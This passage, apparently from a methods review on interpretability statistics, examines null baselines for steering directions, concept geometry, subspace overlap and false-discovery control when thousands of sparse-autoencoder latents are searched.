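The effect rises steeply as the cosine with the real direction increases from zero, then levels off. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3, more than 70 degrees away from the real one, had nearly three-quarters of its effect, well above the 95th percentile for isotropic directions. Beating isotropic directions therefore shows only that the real direction does better than directions almost perpendicular to it. The direction that matters could still be one of many others at a moderate angle to it.

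The KL matching may cause part of the levelling off, for the reason given above. The table also mixes three kinds of direction that differ in more than their cosine, so it describes these 960 directions but doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

A direction can beat every direction sampled for an isotropic null even when it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. In a separate check, Luo and colleagues built directions with a known cosine to this gradient. A cosine of 0.07, or an angle of about 86 degrees, was enough for an average effect of 2.92, while the best of the 320 isotropic directions reached 2.78.

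### Why sign-randomised directions resemble the original

A quarter of the directions produced by randomly flipping the sign of each pair had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, even though the flipping is supposed to remove the concept. The four that had a larger effect than the real direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Across the directions in this null, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

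Suppose, for example, that there are 100 pairs, and each difference *dᵢ* consists of 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a direction of its own, for a total length of 5. In the real sum, the shared parts add up to 300 while the individual parts mostly cancel, leaving about 4 × √100 = 40, so the real direction lies almost exactly along the shared one. With random signs, the shared parts mostly cancel too, leaving about 3 × √100 = 30. The individual parts still come to about 40, so the sum has a length of about 50, and its cosine with the shared direction is typically about 30/50 = 0.6 in absolute value.

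Using 10,000 pairs wouldn't help. The two leftovers would become 300 and 400, and the ratio would still be 0.6.

In the general case, let *u* be the real direction and (1/*n*) Σᵢ *εᵢdᵢ* the null direction before rescaling, where each *εᵢ* is +1 or −1.

1. The component along *u* is (1/*n*) Σᵢ *εᵢ*(*dᵢ*·*u*). The signs are independent, so the variances add up, and the standard deviation is rms(*dᵢ*·*u*)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs.
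2. The squared length is (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *εᵢεⱼ*(*dᵢ*·*dⱼ*). For two different pairs, *εᵢεⱼ* averages zero, so on average only the terms ‖*dᵢ*‖² remain. The typical length is therefore rms(‖*dᵢ*‖)/√*n*.
3. The cosine is the component divided by the length, and √*n* cancels:

SD of the cosine ≈ *A* = rms(*dᵢ*·*u*) / rms(‖*dᵢ*‖)

*A* measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference. For the sycophancy direction it was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. The approximation gets worse when some pairs have much larger differences than others. Luo and colleagues also computed *A* for three collections of text pairs at seven layers each, in two related series of Qwen models. It correlated with the simulated standard deviations at 0.98, with an average error of 0.075. The standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so the resemblance was substantial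 in all 21 cases.

The p-value doesn't become invalid just because different arrangements of signs produce similar directions. If the two members of each pair are exchangeable, the real arrangement is no more likely than any other to produce the largest effect, so the false positive rate stays at its intended level.

The resemblance reduces the test's power. In the extreme case, every pair has the same difference *d*. Each flipped sum is then a multiple of *d*, and rescaling it gives either the real direction or its opposite. About half of the null draws reproduce the real effect in full, so p is about 0.5 even if the steering works perfectly. The more similar the pairs' differences are, the harder it is for their average to outperform this null.

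In the example with 100 pairs, the real average difference has a length of about 3, while the flipped averages have a length of about 0.5. This gap is strong evidence that the pairs agree, but rescaling every direction to the same length or the same KL removes it. Failing to beat sign-randomised directions is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless, while beating them is harder and more informative. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting *A* and the cosines next to the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

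A failed test is also weak evidence if no direction could pass it. Luo and colleagues checked for this with one direction that makes a model continue English text in French and another that makes text less toxic, using 512 test items and 999 draws per null. The French direction passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The toxicity direction, which they expected to be weaker, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These tests used balanced signs, which make the null directions less like the real one, so passing them doesn't show that either direction would beat independently flipped signs. As noted earlier, none of the passes held up when the researchers allowed slightly unfair coin flips.

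The cosine analysis was not part of the original plan, and the link between cosine and effect comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model. Luo and colleagues also built new directions from a fact-checking dataset and tested them in three models. Only Qwen's score moved as intended, and the tests did not establish that steering improved accuracy in any of the three.

### Null directions that average zero

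Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that null directions did almost nothing on average, which seems to conflict with the 26.5%. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj chose each layer and strength on separate data, while limiting the loss of accuracy on three standard tests to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 settings.

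At each setting, Raj compared the real direction with 20 isotropic directions of the same length, 20 sign-randomised directions, and 20 random directions matched on off-target KL. The gain is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counted as positive when the probability moves the intended way. The real directions had an average gain of 0.124.

| Null | Average gain | Settings where the real direction exceeded the null's 97.5th percentile |
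| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic, same length | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Sign-randomised | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Random, same KL | 0.003 | 84.4% |

Individual null directions can have large effects even when their average gain is near zero. Every pattern of random signs is as likely as its reverse, which gives the opposite direction, so large positive and negative gains cancel. Suppose gains are proportional to the cosine with the real direction, and the cosines are spread as widely as in Luo's study. The null gains then average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and one null direction in four has more than half the gain of the real one.

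Raj's method of counting gains can also hide a general effect of disruption. If any disruption raises the probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.05, that counts as a gain of 0.05 when the aim is to increase sycophancy and a loss of 0.05 when the aim is to reduce it. Roughly half the settings have each aim, so the gains and losses cancel. Luo used the same aim for all the isotropic directions, so a general effect would show up in their average.

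The percentile column is more informative than the averages. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest values, and a direction no different from the null would exceed it in 5–10% of settings. The real directions exceeded it far more often, so they were clearly better as a group. But in 30 of the 109 settings, including 15 of the 32 for Llama 3.1, at least one of the 20 sign-randomised directions matched or beat the real one.

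Isotropic directions were the easiest null to beat and sign-randomised ones the hardest, as in Luo's study. The 109 settings reuse only 28 directions, so they are not independent, and Raj treats the percentages as descriptive. Raj's conclusion that the effects depend on the learned directions holds on average, but establishing it for any one behaviour in one model would take more than 20 draws.

Raj also had the models write free text, which another language model scored from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. The hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 after steering in either direction, so testing only the positive direction would have been misleading.

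### Steering towards a letter

A direction can outperform all these nulls and still control something other than the concept. In one set of texts that Luo and colleagues used to build directions, every text that resisted a false claim began with "No" and every text that did not began with "Yes". Flipping the sign of a pair reverses both differences together, so comparison with a sign-randomised null could not show whether the direction controlled resistance to false claims or only a tendency to say "No".

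Luo and colleagues looked for this kind of problem using 64 facts, each in two prompts, one where the user was wrong about the fact and one where the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. Steering raised the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like contradicting the user than correcting mistakes.

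Gao, Peng and colleagues tested a similar confusion more systematically in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions from multiple-choice prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A direction from taboo to expected was therefore also a direction from A to C. They then changed which letter stood for which label while keeping the directions fixed.

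The table gives each effect as a change in log-probability, averaged over four models, after subtracting the average effect of random directions of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
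| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The directions mostly controlled the choice of letter, although they seem to control judgements about social norms in the original arrangement, where they outperformed random directions by 4.63. The other rows show this. In the third row, steering moved the models away from the intended label on average but still pushed them towards the original letter by 3.07.

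This is probably because Gao and colleagues took the activations just before the answer, when the model had read the options and was about to write a letter. The difference between expected and taboo cases then includes the difference between preparing to write C and preparing to write A. When they took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the push towards the original letter fell by 98%.

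They also split each direction into two parts. One lay within the few directions that most affect the probabilities of the letters, and the other was the remainder. The first part made up only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters, while the remainder kept 1.0%.

In a more detailed test, however, which also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, the effect of steering Qwen2.5-7B followed the label more than the letter. On another dataset, of everyday moral judgements, the average effect followed the label in all five rearrangements. So steering on multiple-choice questions can control the concept, but one has to rearrange the answers to check whether it does. Random directions and shuffled labels can't show this, just as they couldn't separate correctness from self-judgement in Lu's study.

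### A 2,552-fold ratio

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares removing concept directions with removing random directions, for 17 concepts in 29 language models. For each concept and model, Henry computed the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, removed that direction, and measured how far the separation between the two groups of texts fell. In the August 2026 version of the paper, removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The median ratio between the two reductions was 2,552.

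Much of that ratio comes from the number of dimensions. Let *w* be the difference between the two group averages, and let *r* be a random unit vector. Removing *r* from every activation changes *w* to

*w* − (*w*·*r*)*r*

and lowers its squared length by (*w*·*r*)². That is a share of cos² of the angle between *w* and *r*, and for a random direction in *d* dimensions this share averages 1/*d*. Henry's models have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, for which 1/*d* ranges from 0.195% to 0.02%, so an average of 0.07% is about what chance predicts. If a concept direction removes 66.3% and a random one removes 1/*d*, the ratio is 0.663*d*, or roughly 340 in the narrowest model and 3,400 in the widest. Henry found the same pattern in the data, where doubling a model's width doubled the ratio, and therefore doesn't treat the ratio as an effect size.

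The 66.3% also needs a better comparison, because the outcome is closely tied to the direction removed. Since *w* is the difference between the two group averages, removing its direction from the activations reduces the distance between those averages to zero. This is true of any two groups of texts. Splitting the texts at random and removing the difference between the two averages would also reduce the separation at that layer by 100%, and the ratio to a random direction would be just as impressive.

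Henry's method removes a direction at one or more layers, always including the final layer, where Henry measures the separation. The separation can still fall by less than 100%, because removing directions at earlier layers changes the later activations, so the direction computed beforehand for the final layer no longer fits exactly. Henry uses the same texts to define the direction and to measure the outcome. A fairer null would shuffle the labels, compute a new difference in means, remove it, and measure the separation between the shuffled groups. If that separation also fell by about two-thirds, the 66.3% fall would reflect the procedure's effect on any difference in means and would not be specific to the concepts.

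A measure that doesn't depend on the same averages can give a different result. In the two Gemma-2 models, removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 38.6% on average. But in the smaller model, a probe still told the two groups apart equally well, with an AUC of 0.95 before and after. In GPT-2, removal lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry concludes that 250 pairs per concept are too few to estimate a stable direction in Gemma-2. The study did not test whether removing the direction changes the models' output.

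The concept direction also beat all ten random directions in all 472 combinations counted. The count excludes 21 combinations, nearly all in two GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation. Including them would lower the success rate from 100% to about 96%. With only ten random directions, the p-value for any single combination cannot be below 1/11.

The same paper also shows how much the number of edits can matter. Henry's method picks layers where a concept's direction supposedly stops rotating. An early test compared removing the direction at those layers with removing it at one other layer, and the chosen layers did better in 94.5% of 382 comparisons. But the method removed directions at 2.57 layers on average, compared with one for the control, and reached much deeper into the network. When Henry gave the control the same number of layers at similar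 depths, the chosen layers did better in 53.3% of 493 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

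## Evidence from angles and shared subspaces

Researchers also compare concept directions by their cosine, taking a large value as a sign that the concepts are related and a value near zero as a sign that the network represents them separately. But the cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, so when *d* is large, random directions usually have a cosine near zero too.

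### The best match in a dictionary

Suppose a researcher has a probe direction for deception and wants the sparse autoencoder latent whose decoder direction comes closest to it. The probability that one random direction has a cosine above *t* with the probe is roughly e^(−*dt*²/2), so among *m* random directions about *m* e^(−*dt*²/2) will exceed *t*. That number falls to one at

*t* = √(2 ln *m* / *d*)

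For 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the formula gives 0.10. This is slightly high, and the largest cosine will typically be about 0.09. A cosine of 0.09 is more than four standard deviations from zero, so it would be impressive for a latent chosen in advance, but it is what the best of 73,728 random directions would produce. A bigger dictionary hardly changes this baseline, which depends on *m* only through its logarithm. A million latents would raise it only to 0.11.

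### Shared means and dominant components

Unrelated directions in a real network can have much larger cosines than this. One cause is that the average activation is usually far from zero. Suppose the average activation for texts about the sea is a shared vector of length 3 plus a sea-specific vector of length 1, and the average for texts about tax is the same shared vector plus a tax-specific vector of length 1. If these three vectors are all at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two averages is 9/10. Subtracting the shared vector from both averages reduces the cosine to zero, and taking a difference in means removes the shared vector automatically.

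Dominant components survive the subtraction. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component, the cosine between two covariance-matched random directions has a standard deviation of about

√(Σ λᵢ²) / Σ λᵢ

which equals 1/√*d* when all the variances are the same. If ten of 2,304 components have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, it is about 0.1 instead of 0.02, and the best of 73,728 such directions will have a cosine of about 0.3 with a typical fixed one. Autoencoder dictionaries are uneven as well. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that the variances of their directions follow a power law, so a few components dominate.

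Whitening removes both effects by subtracting the mean and rescaling the space so that the variance is the same in every direction. It also tends to push vectors towards right angles with each other, which became the central objection in a dispute about hierarchies of concepts.

### Animals, birds and nonsense

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. A language model has one such vector per token and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with the final activation. Park and colleagues whitened the vectors, then computed one vector for each of 593 noun categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from specific to general.

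Their theory starts from steering. Adding an "animal" vector should make the next word more likely to be an animal without favouring birds over mammals. The animal vector must therefore have the same inner product with every animal word. From this they prove that, for a category *w* and a narrower category *z* inside it,

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

so the step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to "animal". In Gemma, the cosines between such pairs were close to zero.

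*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, and its longer successor, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, report that the same code produced similar right angles for emotions and for arbitrary lists (toaster, penguin, jelly). So did the animal categories when random vectors replaced the trained unembeddings. Words for joy scored around zero on the sadness direction, although one might expect opposites to score below zero. A version at ICLR, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

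The argument about whitening is easiest to see with six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions. If one skips the subtraction of the mean, whitening makes the six vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever they were before. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and a narrower one, "lant", that contains only *a*. The blegg vector is the average (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. Its inner product with *a* is 1/3 and its squared length is also 1/3, so

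ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The right angle comes from placing lants among the bleggs and has nothing to do with language. (The post uses the sum *a* + *b* + *c*, which would give 1 − 3 = −2, but Park's definition of a vector's length requires the average.) The argument holds only approximately for Gemma, which has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions.

The post's other argument, that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, doesn't explain this cosine. If the two category vectors were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between ℓ_z − ℓ_w and ℓ_w would be about −0.71, because the difference includes −ℓ_w.

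In a comment on the first post, a researcher who worked on the original paper agreed that it had lacked baselines and described the ones the team had since added. The table gives the cosine between ℓ_w and ℓ_z − ℓ_w for each baseline.

| Vectors | Using all words | Using a separate 70% sample for each category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real, true parent category | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Real, random parent category | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
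| Shuffled among words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

Shuffling gives each word some other word's vector, which destroys meaning but keeps the mammal words a subset of the animal words. In the first column, the shuffled vectors still produce right angles, so nesting alone is enough to produce them. Park and colleagues therefore rely on the second column, where the samples are no longer nested and only the real vectors give values near zero.

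The −0.2 comes from the sampling. For *N* unrelated vectors, the squared length of the average is proportional to 1/*N*, and using 70% of them raises it to 1/(0.7*N*). The inner product between the two category averages depends only on the words they share and stays at 1/*N* on average. So ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) becomes negative, and if the broader category has three times as many words, the cosine is about −0.19. This doesn't happen with real categories because their words have something in common, so leaving out 30% of them barely changes the average.

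The second column is therefore good evidence that words in a category share a direction. Park and colleagues had more direct evidence, since words kept out of the estimate scored near 1 on their category's vector and random words scored near 0. The column is weaker evidence for the theory of right angles. If every animal word belongs to exactly one narrower category, the animal average is a weighted average of the narrower categories' averages. The differences between those averages and the animal average then have a weighted average of zero, and so do their inner products with the animal average. Only the spread of the inner products around zero could count for or against the theory. Park's estimator is not a plain average, so these weighted averages are not exactly zero for their vectors.

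Park and colleagues also tested adding a vector for the contrast between plants and animals. On average, this shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 and those between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. But the shift for mammal and reptile words had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so many individual pairs did shift. The shift for each pair is an inner product of fixed vectors and is the same in every context, so the test only measures the geometry again and adds no evidence about behaviour.

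They also reported that sibling categories form simplices, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four. But any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and the nonsense lists formed simplices too. A reader who repeated the exercise with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, though smaller ones than for animals. The size is more informative than the shape, because averaging unrelated vectors gives a shorter vector than averaging similar ones.

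Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the right angles by how often words occur together, without relying on chance or a special mechanism. They observed that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, fitted an exponential curve to this relationship, and built artificial embeddings from the curve alone. In these embeddings, as in Gemma, the step from a category to a narrower one was nearly perpendicular to the broader category, but not when the parent categories were shuffled.

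Their theory also predicts, unlike Park's, that the main axes of variation split a family tree from coarse to fine, separating animals from plants before birds from fish. Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word. Both Gemma and word2vec, an older word embedding based on co-occurrence, matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. The match held with and without whitening, so the hierarchy is not just a product of whitening. Because word2vec matched too, showing that a language model has a mechanism for categories requires evidence of something that word2vec lacks.

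This evidence covers only unembedding vectors, and Park's method works only for concepts that fit in one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines the same question in intermediate layers and for multi-token names such as Babe Ruth.

### Structure as sensitivity to rotation

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) test for preferred directions without naming any concept in advance. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Their null hypothesis is that the image embeddings are spread evenly in all directions. They rotate each embedding separately at random, which preserves only its length, because applying the same rotation to all of them would also preserve the angles between them.

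They then rescale the main components to equal variance, so that a merely elongated cloud doesn't count as structure, and compare the real and rotated data on two statistics. The first is the average excess kurtosis of the components, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few images have extreme values. A component that is active at one level on 1% of images and zero on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. The second is how sparse the components become under the rotation that makes them as sparse as possible. They search for this rotation in the null data too, so the search doesn't give the real data an unfair advantage.

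Photographs from ImageNet differed clearly from their null on both measures, but images of pure noise (p = 0.62 and 0.81) and random numbers in place of embeddings (p = 0.55 and 0.60) did not. These four large p-values are consistent with a valid test, but confirming that it gives false positives only 5% of the time would take many repetitions, as in Eklund's work on resting brains. The null is also easy to reject. Independent rotations destroy every resemblance between images, so a cluster of near-duplicate photographs could be enough. A small p-value therefore shows that the cloud has some preferred directions, but not that any particular one encodes a concept.

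### A 657-fold overlap

Other claims concern whole subspaces. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice may misbehave on unrelated questions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a careful one. The differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf measured the overlap between two *k*-dimensional subspaces as

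overlap = (1/*k*) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the *k* principal angles between them. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

On average, a fraction *k*/*d* of a random direction's squared length lies inside a *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space, so the null baseline doesn't require simulation. Here, that fraction is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The four persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times as much.

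The ratio is weak evidence about personas, since its maximum, for identical subspaces, is 1,280 times the null, and other contrasts also score high. Subspaces built from contrasts in writing style overlapped by 0.801 (1,025 times the null), and those from contrasts in topic by 0.455 (582 times). Almost any consistent contrast would probably exceed the null. Nadaf's better comparison combines the domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The persona subspace overlapped with the style subspace by 0.182 and with the topic subspace by 0.097, so most of it is distinct from both, at least for these prompts.

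The same study used a more demanding null for another result. Three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 after Nadaf removed a component common to all three. Random directions would have a similarity of 0.014 by chance. Putting random weight changes through the same processing gave 0.11, about eight times as high, because removing a shared component leaves the remainders correlated. The observed similarity is still far above this more appropriate null.

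Nadaf rejects re-initialised weights as a null for a third quantity, the cosine between the first step of fine-tuning and the gradient of a misalignment score. For ten billion trained weights, the 1/√*d* rule gives a random step a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Random weights would give gradients that are orders of magnitude larger, so Nadaf argues that the result would reflect "the numerics of a broken network". This is a good reason not to compare raw inner products, which grow with the gradient, but a weaker reason not to compare cosines, which divide by the gradient's length. The objection doesn't apply to the overlap between subspaces, which involves no gradients. A re-initialised network would be a useful comparison for that overlap because it would show how much of it comes from similar wording in the prompts.

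The analytic null for the gradient is also far too easy to beat. Training on insecure code had a cosine of 0.019 with the misalignment gradient, but training on harmless chat had a higher cosine, 0.024. Nadaf therefore relies on the small but statistically significant difference of 0.0014 between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material.

### Surrogate data from neuroscience

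Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once have the same problem with nulls that discard too much. In motor cortex, for example, the neurons' joint activity seems to rotate, tracing loops when plotted on a suitable plane, but smooth, correlated signals might trace loops anyway. Ordinary shuffling can't test this possibility because, as *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains, shuffling across time points destroys the smoothness and shuffling across task conditions destroys the correlations between neurons.

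In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham proposed testing such claims on artificial recordings that keep several simpler properties at once. Li (2018), in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, lists them as the tuning of single neurons, correlations over time and correlations across neurons. The data form a block of numbers *Z* with three axes, for time, neuron and condition. After subtracting the means, the covariance between times *i* and *j* is

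Σᵀᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σ_c *Z*ᵢₖ_c *Z*ⱼₖ_c

where *k* runs over neurons and *c* over conditions. Similar formulas give the covariances between neurons and between conditions. The method draws surrogate data from the most random distribution that matches the real means and all three sets of covariances on average. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* also uses looser versions that match only the covariances over time, or those over time and neurons, which helps to show which property accounts for a result.

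The researcher then runs the whole analysis on each surrogate. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 surrogates. Rotation that was significant in the full recordings lost significance when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals, so failing this test may just mean that the recording contained too few signals.

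The method would suit claims about how a language model's activations move from token to token, with texts as the conditions. It can't test the angle between two differences in means. Each difference is a weighted sum of the texts' activations, so the inner product of two differences depends only on the inner products between texts. Surrogates that preserve those inner products will reproduce the angle on average, whatever caused it. A surrogate for testing an angle has to preserve only the similarities between texts that have a known cause, such as shared vocabulary. Nava and Wyart did much the same for single words by building embeddings from co-occurrence alone.

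## Controlling false discoveries when thousands of directions are searched

Testing thousands of directions against a null distribution produces thousands of p-values, and researchers mostly report the smallest. If a sparse autoencoder has 32,768 latents and none of them is related to sentiment, testing each one at the 0.05 level still yields about 1,638 "sentiment latents".

The number of comparisons also grows with the number of layers, token positions and concepts searched. Suppose a researcher has an autoencoder of that size at each of four layers, takes activations at three token positions, and looks for ten concepts. That makes 3.9 million comparisons and about 197,000 false positives if there is nothing to find. Trying five steering strengths for each would multiply both numbers by five. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers a similar number,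 with 3.9 million latents in six models. The correction has to count every comparison that could have become the reported result, including those at layers the researcher tried and left out of the paper.

### Three ways to correct ten p-values

The table shows ten made-up p-values, in order, for ten latents. Each of the last three columns gives the limits that one method uses to keep its error rate at 0.05.

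| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
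| 9 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, eight latents pass 0.05.

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and only the first latent passes the resulting threshold. This controls the family-wise error rate, because the probability of at least one false positive in ten tests is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false positive probabilities.

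Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing each with 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses remaining, which is ten for the first test, nine for the second, and so on. It stops at the first failure, which here is the fourth latent, so three pass. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer discoveries, but in a large search it yields hardly any more. After 100 discoveries among 32,768 latents, Holm's threshold is only 0.3% higher than Bonferroni's.

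Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the expected share of false positives among the discoveries instead. With *m* tests and a target rate *q*, their method finds the largest rank *i* for which

*p₍ᵢ₎* ≤ *iq*/*m*

and accepts everything up to that rank. Here seven latents pass. The fifth is above its own limit but passes anyway, because the seventh is below its limit.

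If all ten nulls were true, a cutoff of 0.031 would produce 0.31 false positives on average. Seven latents passed, so the estimated false share is 0.31/7, or 4.4%. Raising the cutoff to 0.046 would add an eighth latent but increase the estimate to 5.75%, above the target. Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of heart attack treatments with 15 outcomes. Three differences were significant under Bonferroni, and their method added a fourth, a reduction in deaths.

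If no latent is related to the concept, every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. A search at *q* = 0.1 then returns an empty list at least 90% of the time. When many latents are related to the concept, the same *q* allows many more false discoveries, and a list of 500 latents may contain about 50 false ones.

The false discovery rate also applies only to the list as a whole. Suppose 90 of 100 discoveries are latents for words like "awful" and ten are surprising. About ten false positives are expected, and they could easily be the ten surprising latents, which are the ones that would go into the paper. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended their method for screening, where a second study checks the candidates. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, chose Holm's method for a search over 24,576 latents because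 they planned to interpret each significant latent by hand.

### Latents that are active together

The original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg method assumed independent tests, but latents aren't independent, since several may respond to the same word. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) points out that the method also works under many kinds of positive dependence, and that a variant called Benjamini–Yekutieli works under any dependence. The variant divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For *m* = 32,768 tests, that sum is about 11, so a target of 0.1 becomes 0.009.

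Even when the average false discovery rate is correct, dependence between latents can give a single list a much higher share of false discoveries. If 1,000 latents are exact copies of each other and unrelated to the concept, they all have the same p-value. At *q* = 0.1, the method accepts all 1,000 if that p-value is below 0.1 and none otherwise. So 90% of searches find nothing and 10% find 1,000 false latents. The false discovery rate is exactly 10%, but every list that contains any latents is entirely false. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Panning for Gold* that ordinary correlations can cause a milder version of this effect.

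Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results probably include overlapping latents. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". It failed on 61. After Holm's correction, 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes, and 105 of them had a large effect (absolute Cohen's *d* above 0.8). The strongest, with *d* = 2.93, was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. The other nine latents in the top ten had effects of 2.66 to 2.90, so several may well be responding to the same 45 sentences.

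Removing the top latent did not repair the model's answers (accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%), and when Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search with five random seeds, it ranked first only once. The association did exist, so the correction had worked. But the corrected p-value, below 10⁻¹⁰, was calculated as if the 300 sentences were independent. In fact, the latent separates one object from seven others, so a test that shuffles whole objects could not give a p-value below 1/8.

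### The cost in null draws

For a lone discovery among 32,768 latents at *q* = 0.1, the Benjamini–Hochberg p-value threshold is 0.1/32,768, or about 0.000003. B null draws can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so a lone latent can't pass with fewer than 327,679 draws, however strong it is.

Fewer null draws are needed when there are more discoveries. If 100 latents all beat every one of their null draws, the p-value limit is 100 times higher and 3,276 draws are enough. Someone who runs 5,000 draws can therefore discover a group of 100 sentiment latents, but not a sentiment latent that is the only one.

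Shuffling the labels 327,679 times takes little compute, because the activations stay the same and each shuffle can be used for every latent. Steering takes much more, because the model has to run again for each random direction. With 128 questions, as in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy test, 327,679 random directions would take about 42 million runs, even if all the latents shared the same directions.

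Researchers can avoid most of this cost by repeating the whole search after each shuffle and keeping only the highest score, as in the earlier example of a "sea" direction found in random numbers. A latent's corrected p-value is then

(1 + number of shuffles whose highest score matches or beats the latent's) / (B + 1)

With 999 shuffles, the p-value can be as low as 0.001, and it needs no further correction. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so latents that overlap in the real data also overlap in the null data. However, the method misses weaker latents because it controls the family-wise error rate, and it works well only if the scores of different latents are on a comparable scale.

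### Searching one half and testing the other

Splitting the data reduces the number of tests. The researcher searches all 32,768 latents on one half of the texts, picks 20, and tests only those on the other half. The Bonferroni limit becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which requires 399 null draws per latent rather than 655,359. Because the second half isn't used to choose the latents, its effect sizes also avoid the selection bias that inflated many correlations in brain imaging. The halves must not share anything a latent might have memorised, so all the sentences from one novel should go in the same half.

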